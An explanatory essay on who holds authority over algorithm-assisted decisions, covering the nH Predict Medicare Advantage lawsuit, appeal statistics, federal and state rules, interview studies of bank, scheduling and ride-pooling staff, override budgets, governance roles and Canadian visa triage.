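An insurer can stop paying only after somebody has looked at the case, so the review date matters. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for a woman who will need skilled care for 25. If a coordinator schedules her review for day 16, a medical director could end payment in the third week. If the review were on day 24, the question of ending payment early would hardly arise. The medical director may never see the prediction and may apply the legal test in good faith, but doctors make some mistakes in borderline cases, and early reviews produce more of them.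 So the people who built the tool may have some effective authority over refusals even if UnitedHealth's description is entirely accurate. The medical directors also depend on the files that coordinators assemble, since about 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays alone.

### What patients and their doctors hear

When payment is about to end, the nursing facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days ahead, with the end date and instructions for appealing. A second form, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, comes only if the patient appeals, so patients have to decide whether to appeal before reading the detailed reasons. This sequence comes from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, rather than from UnitedHealth. CMS regulates both forms, and neither requires the insurer to disclose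 a predicted length of stay or to name the doctor who refused coverage.

The plaintiffs allege that staff rarely shared nH Predict reports with patients or their doctors, and refused requests for them on the grounds that the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. The complaint includes a sample report with a statement that the patient's health plan had received it "for consideration in authorizing care" (Medical Xpress, 2023). This wording casts some doubt on the claim that the tool only helps with planning, but it doesn't show that the plan followed the prediction.

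Patients also struggled to find out who had made the decisions. The plaintiffs had to ask a court to make UnitedHealth identify the employees involved in issuing the notices. UnitedHealth had identified the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases, but objected that identifying everyone involved would mean listing thousands of current and former staff.

### The alleged 1% target

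The public learned about nH Predict mainly from a 2023 series of investigations by Ross and Herman, two reporters at the health news outlet STAT. They described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and on day 17 her insurer stopped paying. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, not UnitedHealth.

A match like that is suggestive, but an accurate tool would often predict a date close to when patients actually stopped qualifying. The medical notes are better evidence. They showed that Walter was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of further care.

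The most serious allegation is that naviHealth employees could lose their jobs if they didn't keep close to the tool's projections. The reporters make it in a summary of their STAT series, *Denied by AI*, where they also write that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days projected. UnitedHealth and naviHealth had repeatedly told them that the tool was merely a guide.

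An overall target would not fix every patient's stay, since long and short stays can cancel out, but it would leave coordinators very little room to extend care. A hypothetical coordinator with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, has 340 predicted days, so a 1% allowance is 3.4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, that is more than twice the allowance, and the coordinator can meet the target only if other patients leave earlier than predicted. Coordinators would keep the formal right to approve more care, but using it would make the target harder to meet.

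The plaintiffs make the same allegation, but they cite STAT for it, so the complaint is not an independent source. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the target, the discipline and the use of the tool in place of doctors. No court has yet ruled on any of the three.

The majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the report in the court's *Order* (2026), writing that the company's refusal rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

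The subcommittee's figures don't show what caused the rise. naviHealth's staff, procedures and software arrived together, so the effect of nH Predict is hard to isolate, and the pandemic makes 2020 a poor baseline. The figures also concern approval before admission, where the tool's role is especially unclear. UnitedHealth says that medical directors never relied on the tool to refuse an admission and that coordinators have not used it in admission reviews since May 2023 (which implies that they used it before then).

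Evidence on length of stay fits the allegation better. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* summarises what it describes as the one peer-reviewed study of the tool's effects. The researchers found a 13% reduction in coverage of care after hospital, with no significant change in how likely patients were to enter a skilled nursing facility. Stays of more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%, which implies a drop from roughly 13% of stays to under 6%. One would expect that pattern if the tool mainly affected when payment ended. But the study can't show whether the patients who left sooner still needed care, and an insurer would say that some of the earlier long stays were unnecessary.

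### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), by a prominent critic of the insurance industry, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023 and are seeking to represent everyone whom UnitedHealth refused care because of nH Predict.

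In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these plans. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that UnitedHealth's plan documents promised members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The remaining claims therefore depend on whether clinicians made the decisions. If they did, UnitedHealth kept its promise, even if some of the decisions were bad.

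The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that the allegations were unfounded and that medical directors make the decisions. Tunheim had noted that UnitedHealth denied "any use" of nH Predict, yet a year later its lawyers explained how coordinators use it. The earlier denial may have meant only that the tool was not used to refuse coverage.

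The magistrate judge's order of March 2026 decided what UnitedHealth must hand over. The company has to produce documents on:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- who designed, approved and introduced it;
- who sits on UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and how the board oversaw the tool;
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors;
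- what savings it expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth.

The defendant does not have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool. That limit seems sensible in a dispute about authority, because the code could show how the tool arrived at 17 days for a particular patient, but not whether a coordinator who allowed 25 would get into trouble. The pay and discipline records might show that. But this material goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers, some of it possibly under seal, so a patient who receives a notice tomorrow will learn nothing from it.

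The judge postponed the main question, whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The two sides have since argued about money. The plaintiffs say they overpaid for plans that didn't provide decisions by clinicians. UnitedHealth replied with a "filed-rate" defence, the argument that courts can't reconsider prices filed with a regulator. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the company had raised this defence more than a year too late.

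On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. It also asked the parties to propose new dates for later steps. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a timetable under which the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a further scheduling order dated 18 September. The plaintiffs were still preparing to ask for class status, so a ruling on who made the refusals is probably a long way off.

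### What appeal figures can prove

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior approval in 2023, according to the figures Potter collects. They refused 3.2 million, or about 6%. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

People often take the last figure to mean that insurers get four refusals in five wrong. An invented example shows why it can't mean that. Out of 100 refusals, patients appeal 10 and win 8. That is 80% of appeals, but only 8% of refusals. Nobody has re-examined the other 90. If a share $q$ of those would also have succeeded on appeal, the share of all refusals that would fall is

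$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times q = 0.08 + 0.9q$$

The answer is 8% if none of the 90 would have succeeded, 26% if a fifth would have, and 98% if all would have. The appeal figures are compatible with all three.

Narrowing the range would require knowing how people who appeal differ from people who don't. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, which would make $q$ lower than 80%. But some people with excellent cases don't appeal because they are very ill, confused or alone, or can't risk being billed for the days they spend waiting. Both surely happen, and the first probably affects the average more, but that is a guess.

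A reversal also doesn't always show that the first decision was wrong on the information available, because an appeal may supply a missing test result or a doctor's letter. The national figures cover many insurers and many kinds of care, most of which don't involve nH Predict. To show that the software is at fault, a critic would have to compare similar refusals made with and without it.

The plaintiffs infer the "90% error rate" that headlines attach to nH Predict from their belief that more than 90% of refusals are reversed through appeals. No one has measured the tool's errors directly. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal, but the study they cite covers insurance bought on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. The Medicare Advantage figure is 12%, which is still low enough that most refusals stand without review by anyone outside the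 insurer.

In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department published a review of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had made during one week in June 2019. It avoided the selection problem by sampling refusals at random, whether or not anyone had appealed. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests for prior approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but if the same rate had applied to the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, more than 400,000 of them would have been wrongful. The sample predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealth by a month, so it isn't evidence for or against nH Predict there.

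### Rules that put a clinician in charge

Ziegler (2026) recounts that, after STAT's series, more than fifty members of Congress wrote to CMS asking for closer oversight of Medicare Advantage insurers. CMS had already issued a rule in April 2023 requiring these insurers, from 2024, to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

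In February 2024 CMS told insurers that under its coverage rules they may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but the prediction alone can't justify ending payment. Someone must reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer meets the conditions for coverage.

This is a good rule about the grounds for a decision, and it addresses the central complaint about nH Predict almost word for word. But it does little to help a patient find out whether an insurer has followed it. The patient can get a detailed explanation by appealing, but the explanation will cover her medical condition, and an insurer that had worked backwards from a predicted date could write much the same one. Since January 2026, a separate federal rule has required insurers to give the doctor or facility a specific reason when they refuse prior approval. It also requires them to publish yearly totals of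 refusals and successful appeals, which will let people compare insurers, though with all the problems of reversal rates just described.

Several states have passed laws that allow only clinicians to refuse care. Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law also forbids insurers to let software base a decision solely on data about groups of patients. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal personally, using independent judgment.

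California comes closest to telling people who decided. When an insurer there refuses a request, its letter to the patient's doctor must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. This requirement is older than the law on AI, and it is probably more useful to a patient than a statement that the insurer uses algorithms, because the doctor can call the professional and dispute the refusal. But the name goes to the doctor, so the patient has to ask for it.

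These laws have two large gaps. One is that they mostly don't reach the patients in the nH Predict case, because federal standards displace state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, apart from laws on licensing and solvency. The other is that a doctor's signature may mean very little. Potter describes a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, over a system called PxDx, which the plaintiffs say let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, a physician made every one of those decisions, and human review was nominal. UnitedHealth, for its part, maintains that only physicians ever refused care, so a law that merely reserves refusals to clinicians would change nothing in the system it describes. Arizona's demand for personal review and independent judgment is stronger, but enforcing it would take evidence of how long doctors spend on a file and what happens to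 those who approve too much. (Courts in Europe have faced a similar problem with drivers whom Uber's software removed.)

Medicare has begun its own test of AI-assisted approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It applies to traditional Medicare, which has required prior approval for very few services. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The list does not include nursing-home stays. A doctor can still treat a patient without submitting a request, but the claim is then reviewed before Medicare pays.

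CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a request doesn't qualify. The doctor or hospital receives reasons, can resubmit the request any number of times and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician. The reasons are easier to get than with the nursing-home notices, because they come with the refusal instead of only after an appeal.

The weak point is how CMS pays the companies. They receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they stop wasteful care, so they earn more from refusals than from approvals. CMS adjusts the payment for measures of quality, which may restrain them, but the reviewing clinician still works for or under a company with a financial interest in the decision. The arrangement is at least public, so a patient in Ohio can look up which company screens requests there and how it makes its money. Frances Walter could not have learned this about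 nH Predict from a notice in 2019. It is much harder to learn whether the clinician who refused a request made an independent judgment or accepted the software's recommendation. CMS could help by publishing how often each company's clinicians override a recommendation to refuse and how long they spend on the requests they turn down.

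## Staff who must explain or follow an AI system

Interviews with people who work with the software every day can show how much staff can change an AI-assisted decision. For *Making the Invisible Visible*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 such people in the United States: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people in a mixed group labelled "management", which included two crew members at multinational chains.

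All 16 interviewees had used a decision-support system for at least three months. Each interview took about an hour at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers labelled 102 concepts in the transcripts, grouped them into eleven categories and compared the three fields. A second coder labelled a tenth of the material and agreed closely with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The labelling is fairly dependable, but 16 people can't represent American workers, and Lee and colleagues chose the three fields because they differed, not to cover the full range of work.

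### Assistant, arbiter and manager

The fields differed most in who made the final decision. In the doctors' workplaces, the software suggested diagnoses or marked possible abnormalities on a scan, and the doctor decided. A radiologist told the researchers that the human was "still the gold standard".

In the banks, staff entered a customer's finances into an automated underwriting system, the system approved or refused the loan, and staff explained the result.

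In the third group, the AI system had the role of a manager, and everyone expected its output to be followed. At the chains, software assigned shifts and positions using measures such as workers' performance and skills. One crew member compared it to a new boss. Someone came in once a week to check that staff were following it, and "there's nothing we can do to change its output".

The three roles are useful terms, but there is little evidence that they are distinct types. Each role corresponds mainly to one field, so the study can't separate the effect of being an arbiter from the effect of working in a bank, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Some individuals also fit their group's role badly. For one marketing manager in the third group, the software was closer to an assistant, because it recommended when and where to place advertisements and the manager sometimes refused to let it make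 the final decision.

A single system can probably play different roles for different users. Experienced workers worried that trainees would rely on the software too much, and early-career staff had trouble getting the background they needed to check its output. All six doctors complained that the software gave them too little information about how certain its output was. A senior radiologist can look at a marked scan and disagree with the mark. A trainee has the same formal right to disagree but may have no grounds for doing so, and will then accept the mark.

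### What loan staff answer for

The bankers had once judged applications themselves, but now they passed on results they often couldn't explain, and several relied on their best guess. One loan officer said that part of the job was to educate clients, which was hard with a system that "just says 'no' and 'refer with caution'". A branch manager said the system left staff "in the dark" about things they needed to know to help customers.

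The hypothetical loan officer and Centrelink's compliance staff both had to answer for an outcome that the system, or someone else, had decided. Lee and colleagues introduced the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this position. They describe the authority as having shifted to AI, but someone at each bank chose to use the underwriting system, and someone there or at a vendor decided what it would treat as too risky. The researchers didn't interview any of those people, so the study can't show who or what took over the authority that branch staff lost.

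To "answer for" a decision can mean giving reasons to a customer or facing consequences from an employer. The bankers had to give customers reasons, but it is less clear that their employers would punish them if an approved borrower later defaulted. The crew members' problem was with their employer, since many workers in their group thought the scheduling software tracked their performance and reported it to managers.

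For a customer, the main danger is well-meant but bad advice. Suppose a woman earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,800 of it (45%) towards debts, and the lender's system refuses anyone above 43%. She would qualify if she cut her payments by $80 a month. The banker sees only a refusal and a general warning, guesses that her credit history is too short, and suggests that she take out a credit card and use it. Following this advice adds $40 a month to her payments and raises her ratio to 46%, which puts her further from qualifying.

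Two of the bankers thought they would also have made better decisions than the system in unusual cases, such as a bankruptcy that followed health insurance problems or a natural disaster. They may be right, but nobody tested this. In such cases, a banker can see why the customer might be a good risk but can't do anything about it. Bankers also valued that the system applied the same rules to every customer.

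When a customer asks why a decision was made, the question may not get past the most junior employee. One 21-year-old banker found it difficult to ask senior colleagues for help because the AI system's output gave her no starting point for a question.

### Invented reasons at a German bank

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes what loan consultants at a large German bank did with the reasons they were given for each refusal by a machine-learning tool. The consultants had previously been able to approve a borderline loan at a higher interest rate. In 2017 the bank handed these decisions to the tool, hoping for more consistency and fewer defaults. Consultants entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". After a refusal, the tool produced a page of bullet points with approximate reasons.

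The researchers interviewed or talked informally with 55 consultants and 15 customers, and observed the work for about 31 days between 2019 and 2025. Consultants generally did not let customers see the page, for example by not turning the screen towards them. When the stated reason made no sense to the consultants, they gave a more familiar one instead. One found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

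In another meeting, a consultant blamed a problem in the customer's credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up. If there was no such entry, the customer could have spent weeks trying to correct it.

The consultants concealed the system's role because they feared for their jobs, not to protect a trade secret. A customer who saw that a consultant only typed in numbers might apply online instead. Mayer and colleagues call this practice "masking". It hid both who had decided and why, since the customer left believing that an expert had weighed the case.

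The researchers compared the bank with two other workplaces, where the explanations improved. At a plant-breeding company, machines took over seed sorting from experienced sorters. At first, when a batch failed, the sorters told the supply chain managers it was because of its colour, whether or not the machine had judged it by colour. The managers complained that this didn't help them decide where to ship the seed. So the sorters learned to read the machine's images, and the two groups began meeting weekly.

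At a consumer goods firm, software scored job candidates, and recruiters presented the selected candidates to senior managers. The managers had never had a high opinion of the recruiters' judgment, so the recruiters displayed the scores prominently. After managers asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters spent four months working with developers to add benchmarks and suggestions for interview questions.

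Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated contact. Seed sorters and recruiters kept dealing with the same people and heard their complaints, while a loan customer typically came once, or a few times over several years, and could try another bank. Power probably mattered too, since the recruiters' appraisals depended on managers approving their candidates and no loan customer had comparable power over a consultant.

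These researchers use "authority" to mean the expectation that clients will accept what an expert tells them, not the power to decide an outcome. Managers took the recruiters' advice more seriously after the recruiters had stopped choosing the candidates, so the recruiters gained authority while losing the power to decide. An outsider who judged by how people behaved in the meeting would have wrongly concluded that the recruiters had more power over the choice than before.

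From a candidate's point of view, the improvements also went to the wrong people, because the recruiters redesigned the reports for managers. The study gives no sign that candidates whom the software screened out received any of these improvements.

### Drivers who apologise for the route

Ride-pooling drivers can face several dissatisfied passengers at once. Shucle, a South Korean service run by the carmaker Hyundai, uses software to match passengers, choose routes and set the order of stops. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 16 Shucle drivers, who are employees rather than gig workers.

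Routing software can work as intended and still annoy people. If a detour adds six minutes to one passenger's trip but saves another a twenty-minute wait, it may be a good decision for the service even though it is bad for the passenger already on board. She can't complain to the software, so she complains to the driver.

The drivers described four ways of coping:

- watching for trouble, for instance by checking a passenger's face in the mirror when a detour appears on the screen;
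- apologising and calming people down;
- improvising an explanation;
- changing how they carry out the instruction, with a shortcut or a stop near the official one.

One driver apologised "like I'm the one who's late", and another sped to make up for accumulated delays. Sohn and colleagues call this labour "frontstage mediation work" because the driver does it in front of the passenger while the software's reasoning stays hidden.

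The drivers had little training in how the software made decisions. Some told passengers that another rider had joined, which the passengers could see for themselves. One said that the route was the most efficient overall, which may well have been true, but a driver could not check it. Passenger ratings count towards a driver's evaluation, so a driver can get a worse record because of a route the software chose. This gave the drivers good reason to say something soothing.

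When a driver does this well, the passenger stays calm and no complaint reaches the operator, so the people who could change the routing don't learn which detours upset passengers. The vehicle's log may record that the driver left the route but not the reason, so a favour to a passenger can look like disobedience. These accounts come from one service, and the researchers present their concept as preliminary. They didn't interview passengers for it, so it isn't known how many passengers blamed the driver or understood that software had chosen the route.

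### How workarounds differ from overrides

A workaround is a way of getting past a system's output or limits without permission, while an override is permitted. The same act can be either. A crew member who swaps positions with a colleague is overriding the schedule if the employer allows swaps and working around it if not. For the person the decision is about, the main difference is that an override should leave a name, a date and a reason that someone can examine later, while a workaround usually leaves a misleading record or none.

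| Workaround | Example | What a later reader of the records would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the output | Crew members arrange the work as they prefer | Staff who didn't comply, with no reason given |
| Adjusting the inputs | A banker re-enters irregular overtime as salary until a loan passes (invented) | An ordinary approval |
| Keeping a private method | An employee reshapes data with a personal script before a chatbot reads it | A chatbot that handles the data well |
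| Using unapproved tools | An official pastes a case into a public chatbot and copies the answer (invented) | The official's own work |

At one of the chains, staff who ignored the software would follow it for a while after an inspector nagged them, then go back to working the way they preferred, even though they knew this might reduce productivity somewhat. Lee and colleagues also report that conflicts over such systems led some workers to enter inaccurate information.

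Staff can adjust inputs honestly. A banker who tries a smaller loan or a longer repayment period, and tells the customer, is giving advice. The 21-year-old banker wanted a feature for this, and asked which "levers" to pull after a refusal. If the bank doesn't provide one, staff can only experiment with live applications, which makes it easier to go from adjusting the loan terms to entering false information.

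The private script comes from a first-person account by Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Work*. A university project wanted non-technical staff to be able to question records of a staff development fund through Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. One faculty's log would exceed 35,000 rows a year, too many for the assistant to process at once. The account's narrator wrote a script that summarised the data first, and developed it privately amid disputes with a manager and a senior leader. The script became part of an unofficial "shadow" system outside the university's normal controls. A colleague who used the assistant could easily think that it had read the whole log, when in fact the script's writer had decided what to keep. (The account gives only one side of the quarrel, and it is a single case.)

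In *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap*, Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people at a Kenyan public organisation and found widespread "shadow AI", in which employees adopted generative AI on their own while formal controls lagged behind. Managers responded with informal guidance and more human oversight, and people remained accountable for the work. If staff used such a tool on someone's case, that person might have no way to learn that software had played a part, because the organisation might not know.

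Workarounds are good evidence about where authority lies. When a crew rearranges its shifts and the shop still opens on time, the crew evidently has some effective authority that isn't in its job descriptions. Several workarounds for the same rule also suggest that the rule fits the work badly. But only people who know about the workarounds can use this evidence, and staff have strong reasons to hide them. Suppose bankers quietly adjust 30 applications a month to get past a rule that treats seasonal workers as unemployed. Head office sees 30 normal approvals and no complaints, so it keeps the rule. A seasonal worker at another branch, whose banker doesn't adjust applications, is refused. She can't cite the other 30 cases because there is no official record of the adjustments.

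### The objection from people who rely on the schedule

A supply chain analyst, whom Lee and colleagues also describe as a manager, was impatient with colleagues who ignored the software and said they needed to know that not following its output "breaks everything for everyone else".

This is a serious point, and it is strongest where one person's instructions depend on another's. If software moves a packer from line A to line B for the afternoon, and she stays because she thinks the move is pointless, line B is one person short, its lorry leaves half full, and B's supervisor has to explain why. Her decision has caused problems for people who didn't know she had made it. A Shucle driver who makes an extra stop for one passenger may likewise delay the next.

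The objection to approving loans outside the rules is that it treats customers unequally, because help goes to those who happen to meet a sympathetic banker. Such approvals don't usually disrupt other customers' applications.

The objection doesn't show that staff should simply obey, though. Lee and colleagues found that when someone failed to cooperate with a system, the system often didn't flag where the breakdown had occurred or who was involved. An open way to refuse an instruction would have given line B some warning. The analyst's own wishes are another reason to offer one, because the analyst missed having a say in decisions and said that making mistakes had been a way to learn.

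### Overrides as a limited supply

Authorised departures have limits too. A caseworker who may move a homeless family into better housing can do so only when a place is free, and may attract a supervisor's attention by doing it too often. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a budget. Their model gives a caseworker a fixed number to use over a fixed number of periods. Let $V(\tau,k)$ be the total benefit she can expect with $\tau$ periods left and $k$ overrides in hand. In the current period she should use one only if the gain is at least

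$$V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

In an invented example, a staff member handles one case in each of two periods and can override the standard placement only once. In half of all cases, the standard placement is the best one. In the other half, an override would add 2, 6 or 10 months of stable housing, each equally often. The average gain over all cases is 3 months, so an override saved for the second period is worth 3 months. In the first period, she should therefore pass over a 2-month gain but override for a gain of 6 or 10 months, which occurs in a third of cases.

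Suppose the gains are spread differently, so that of the cases where an override helps, nine in ten gain 2 months and one in ten gains 42. The average is still 3 months, but she should now override in just 5% of first-period cases and wait for the rare family that would gain 42 months. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad class of distributions: the best rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size, so doubling every gain would leave the rate unchanged. A low override rate may therefore also come from a caseworker who is saving her overrides.

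The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers at that time relied on professional judgment, without advice from an algorithm, so the "overrides" in this comparison are exceptions to the caseworkers' own habits. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the usual pattern of placements, and counted every departure from the tree as an override.

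These exceptions did vary with the supply of places. Transitional housing was the scarce option and an emergency shelter was the default. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would send the household to a shelter instead were 19% lower after a week in which about four more households than usual had left transitional housing. Exceptions in the other direction became more common, but the evidence for that is weaker. The odds of an exception of either kind were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and exceptions were more frequent in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in November, December or June. Staffing could explain the calendar pattern, or families who had waited over the weekend might have been in worse shape by Monday. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out either explanation.

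Vacancies are a good reason for a placement, but a family that asked why it got a shelter bed would learn little from an account of its own circumstances if the reason was that nobody had moved out that week. Organisations can also create scarcity on purpose. A target for average stays, such as the one reporters described at naviHealth, would limit how many exceptions each coordinator could make, and patients could not see that limit.

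### Naming who may override, explain and change the rule

Lee and colleagues want employers to deliberately design the division of authority along with the software, and to give workers a say in decisions they must answer for. The hypothetical lender with the cut-off of 620 could put three rules in writing. A loan officer may reverse a refusal when the file is missing a documented fact, such as a debt the applicant has repaid. A credit analyst who can see what went into the score answers questions about the reasons for a decision within two working days. The credit risk committee can move the cut-off, and each month it receives a list of the refusals that officers wanted to reverse but couldn't.

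The analyst would spare the officer from guessing. The monthly list would turn some secret workarounds into open requests, and the committee would hear about a rule that fits seasonal workers badly. If the refusal letter described all three roles, an applicant who scored 611 could tell whether she needed to correct her file or argue with the committee. However, staff may see the list as another way of monitoring them. Sohn and colleagues warn against turning the drivers' hidden work into more metrics, and their warning would also apply to a lender that used the list to find troublesome officers.

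Naming people can also make things worse. If the lender prints the officer's name as the person responsible but gives the officer no more power, applicants learn only whom to blame. European rules about the people who oversee such systems are meant to prevent this, as the cases on credit scoring and Uber show. The German consultants had a clear role as explainers and a page of reasons to work from, but they still made reasons up. Sending that page straight to the customer, with the name of someone who could explain what "unstable financial situation" meant, would have helped more. At Robodebt, Colleen Taylor knew whom to tell and told them, but nobody with the power to stop the averaging acted.

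Few organisations seem to have this problem yet. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, surveyed senior staff at 351 organisations in six world regions, 73% of which already used AI. They asked about formal roles such as chief AI officer, AI ethics officer, algorithmic auditor or governance committee, and sorted the organisations into four profiles.

The "governance absence" profile contains 72 organisations (20.5% of the total), none of which has such a role. Two-thirds of the organisations in the "symbolic" profile have no formal role either. Across all four profiles, about 137 organisations (39%) lack one.

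Respondents also reported how much power the most senior role had. In 16.5% of the organisations it could approve or veto AI systems. In 32.2% it was advisory, in 16.0% it was limited to documentation or compliance, and in 11.1% respondents called it symbolic. The rest didn't know or gave no usable answer. The most common answer about whom the role reported to was "not sure", from 79 organisations. The researchers had selected these senior people partly for their knowledge of how their organisations govern AI, so if they don't know who is above the AI ethics officer, a customer has little chance of finding out.

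The percentages are rough. Frimpong and Botchey didn't draw a representative sample, and they found organisations partly by searching for governance job titles, which probably makes such roles look more common than they are. About 285 respondents described the authority of their top role, but by the count above only about 214 organisations had one, so some respondents may have been describing informal arrangements. A veto over systems also differs from the three powers at the lender. A chief AI officer may be able to stop a bank from buying an underwriting tool but have no way to reopen one customer's refusal.

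There is almost no direct evidence that clearer roles help decision subjects. Frimpong and Botchey measured no outcomes, and Lee and colleagues interviewed no customers or patients. The most encouraging result comes from the seed company, where explanations improved once the sorters understood the machine's images and had to answer questions from the same people every week. But those people were colleagues with a regular meeting, and the decisions were about seeds rather than people. The argument for naming roles at a bank rests mostly on the common-sense point that people can't use a power of correction they don't know exists.

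A lender could test it fairly cheaply by describing the three roles in the refusal letters from half its branches, chosen at random, and having someone independent re-examine a random sample of refusals from every branch. The useful figure would be the share of mistaken refusals the lender had already corrected, since a count of complaints might rise simply because people knew where to send them.

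## Visa applications sorted by software before an officer decides

In Canada, only an officer can refuse a visitor visa. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has said so for years, and the court cases so far support it. But software sorts the applications first, which affects how closely an officer looks at each one. Other software may then condense the file for the officer to read. Applicants seldom find out about either step.

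### Chinook and the triage system

Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool that puts applicants' details in a spreadsheet, so officers don't have to click through several screens of the department's case management system to find them. An officer can see several applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches, according to a government affidavit that the immigration lawyer Meurrens summarises in *Chinook*.

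IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30% in a sample of overseas offices. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. That seems right, but Chinook does more than display information. Experienced officers can add keywords, called "indicators", to warn colleagues of a worrying trend or to have them hurry an application, such as one from someone travelling to a wedding. Chinook also supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt.

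The triage system uses machine learning. IRCC introduced it in 2018 for visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 the department updated the models for both countries and added a third for the rest of the world, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a note written to prepare the minister for questions in parliament. Officers wrote some of the system's rules, and others came from patterns in past decisions.

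The department says the system sorts applications by complexity, while lawyers and researchers often say it sorts them by risk. The two descriptions overlap. In its account of a similar tool, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes routine cases as those an officer would very likely approve, so a "complex" case is, on average, more likely to be refused.

(A separate Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which dates from 2023, looks for patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud. Staff in risk assessment units use the patterns to choose applications for further checks. IRCC says that the tool's output doesn't go directly to the officers who decide, though they can receive the results of the checks.)

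Even specialists confuse Chinook with the triage tools. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026), an article by a certified specialist in immigration law, describes Chinook as a tool for triage. The distinction matters because the worry about Chinook is that an officer may refuse someone without having read the evidence, while the worry about triage is that somebody earlier in the process decided whose evidence an officer would need to read.

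### From application to refusal letter

Suppose a retired teacher in Nairobi applies to visit her daughter in Toronto. The triage system first checks whether her application is routine. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives an example of routine applicants: certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. If she were one of them, the software could approve her eligibility, meaning that she meets the conditions for a visitor. An officer would then check her admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and make the final decision. The officer could also reconsider her eligibility.

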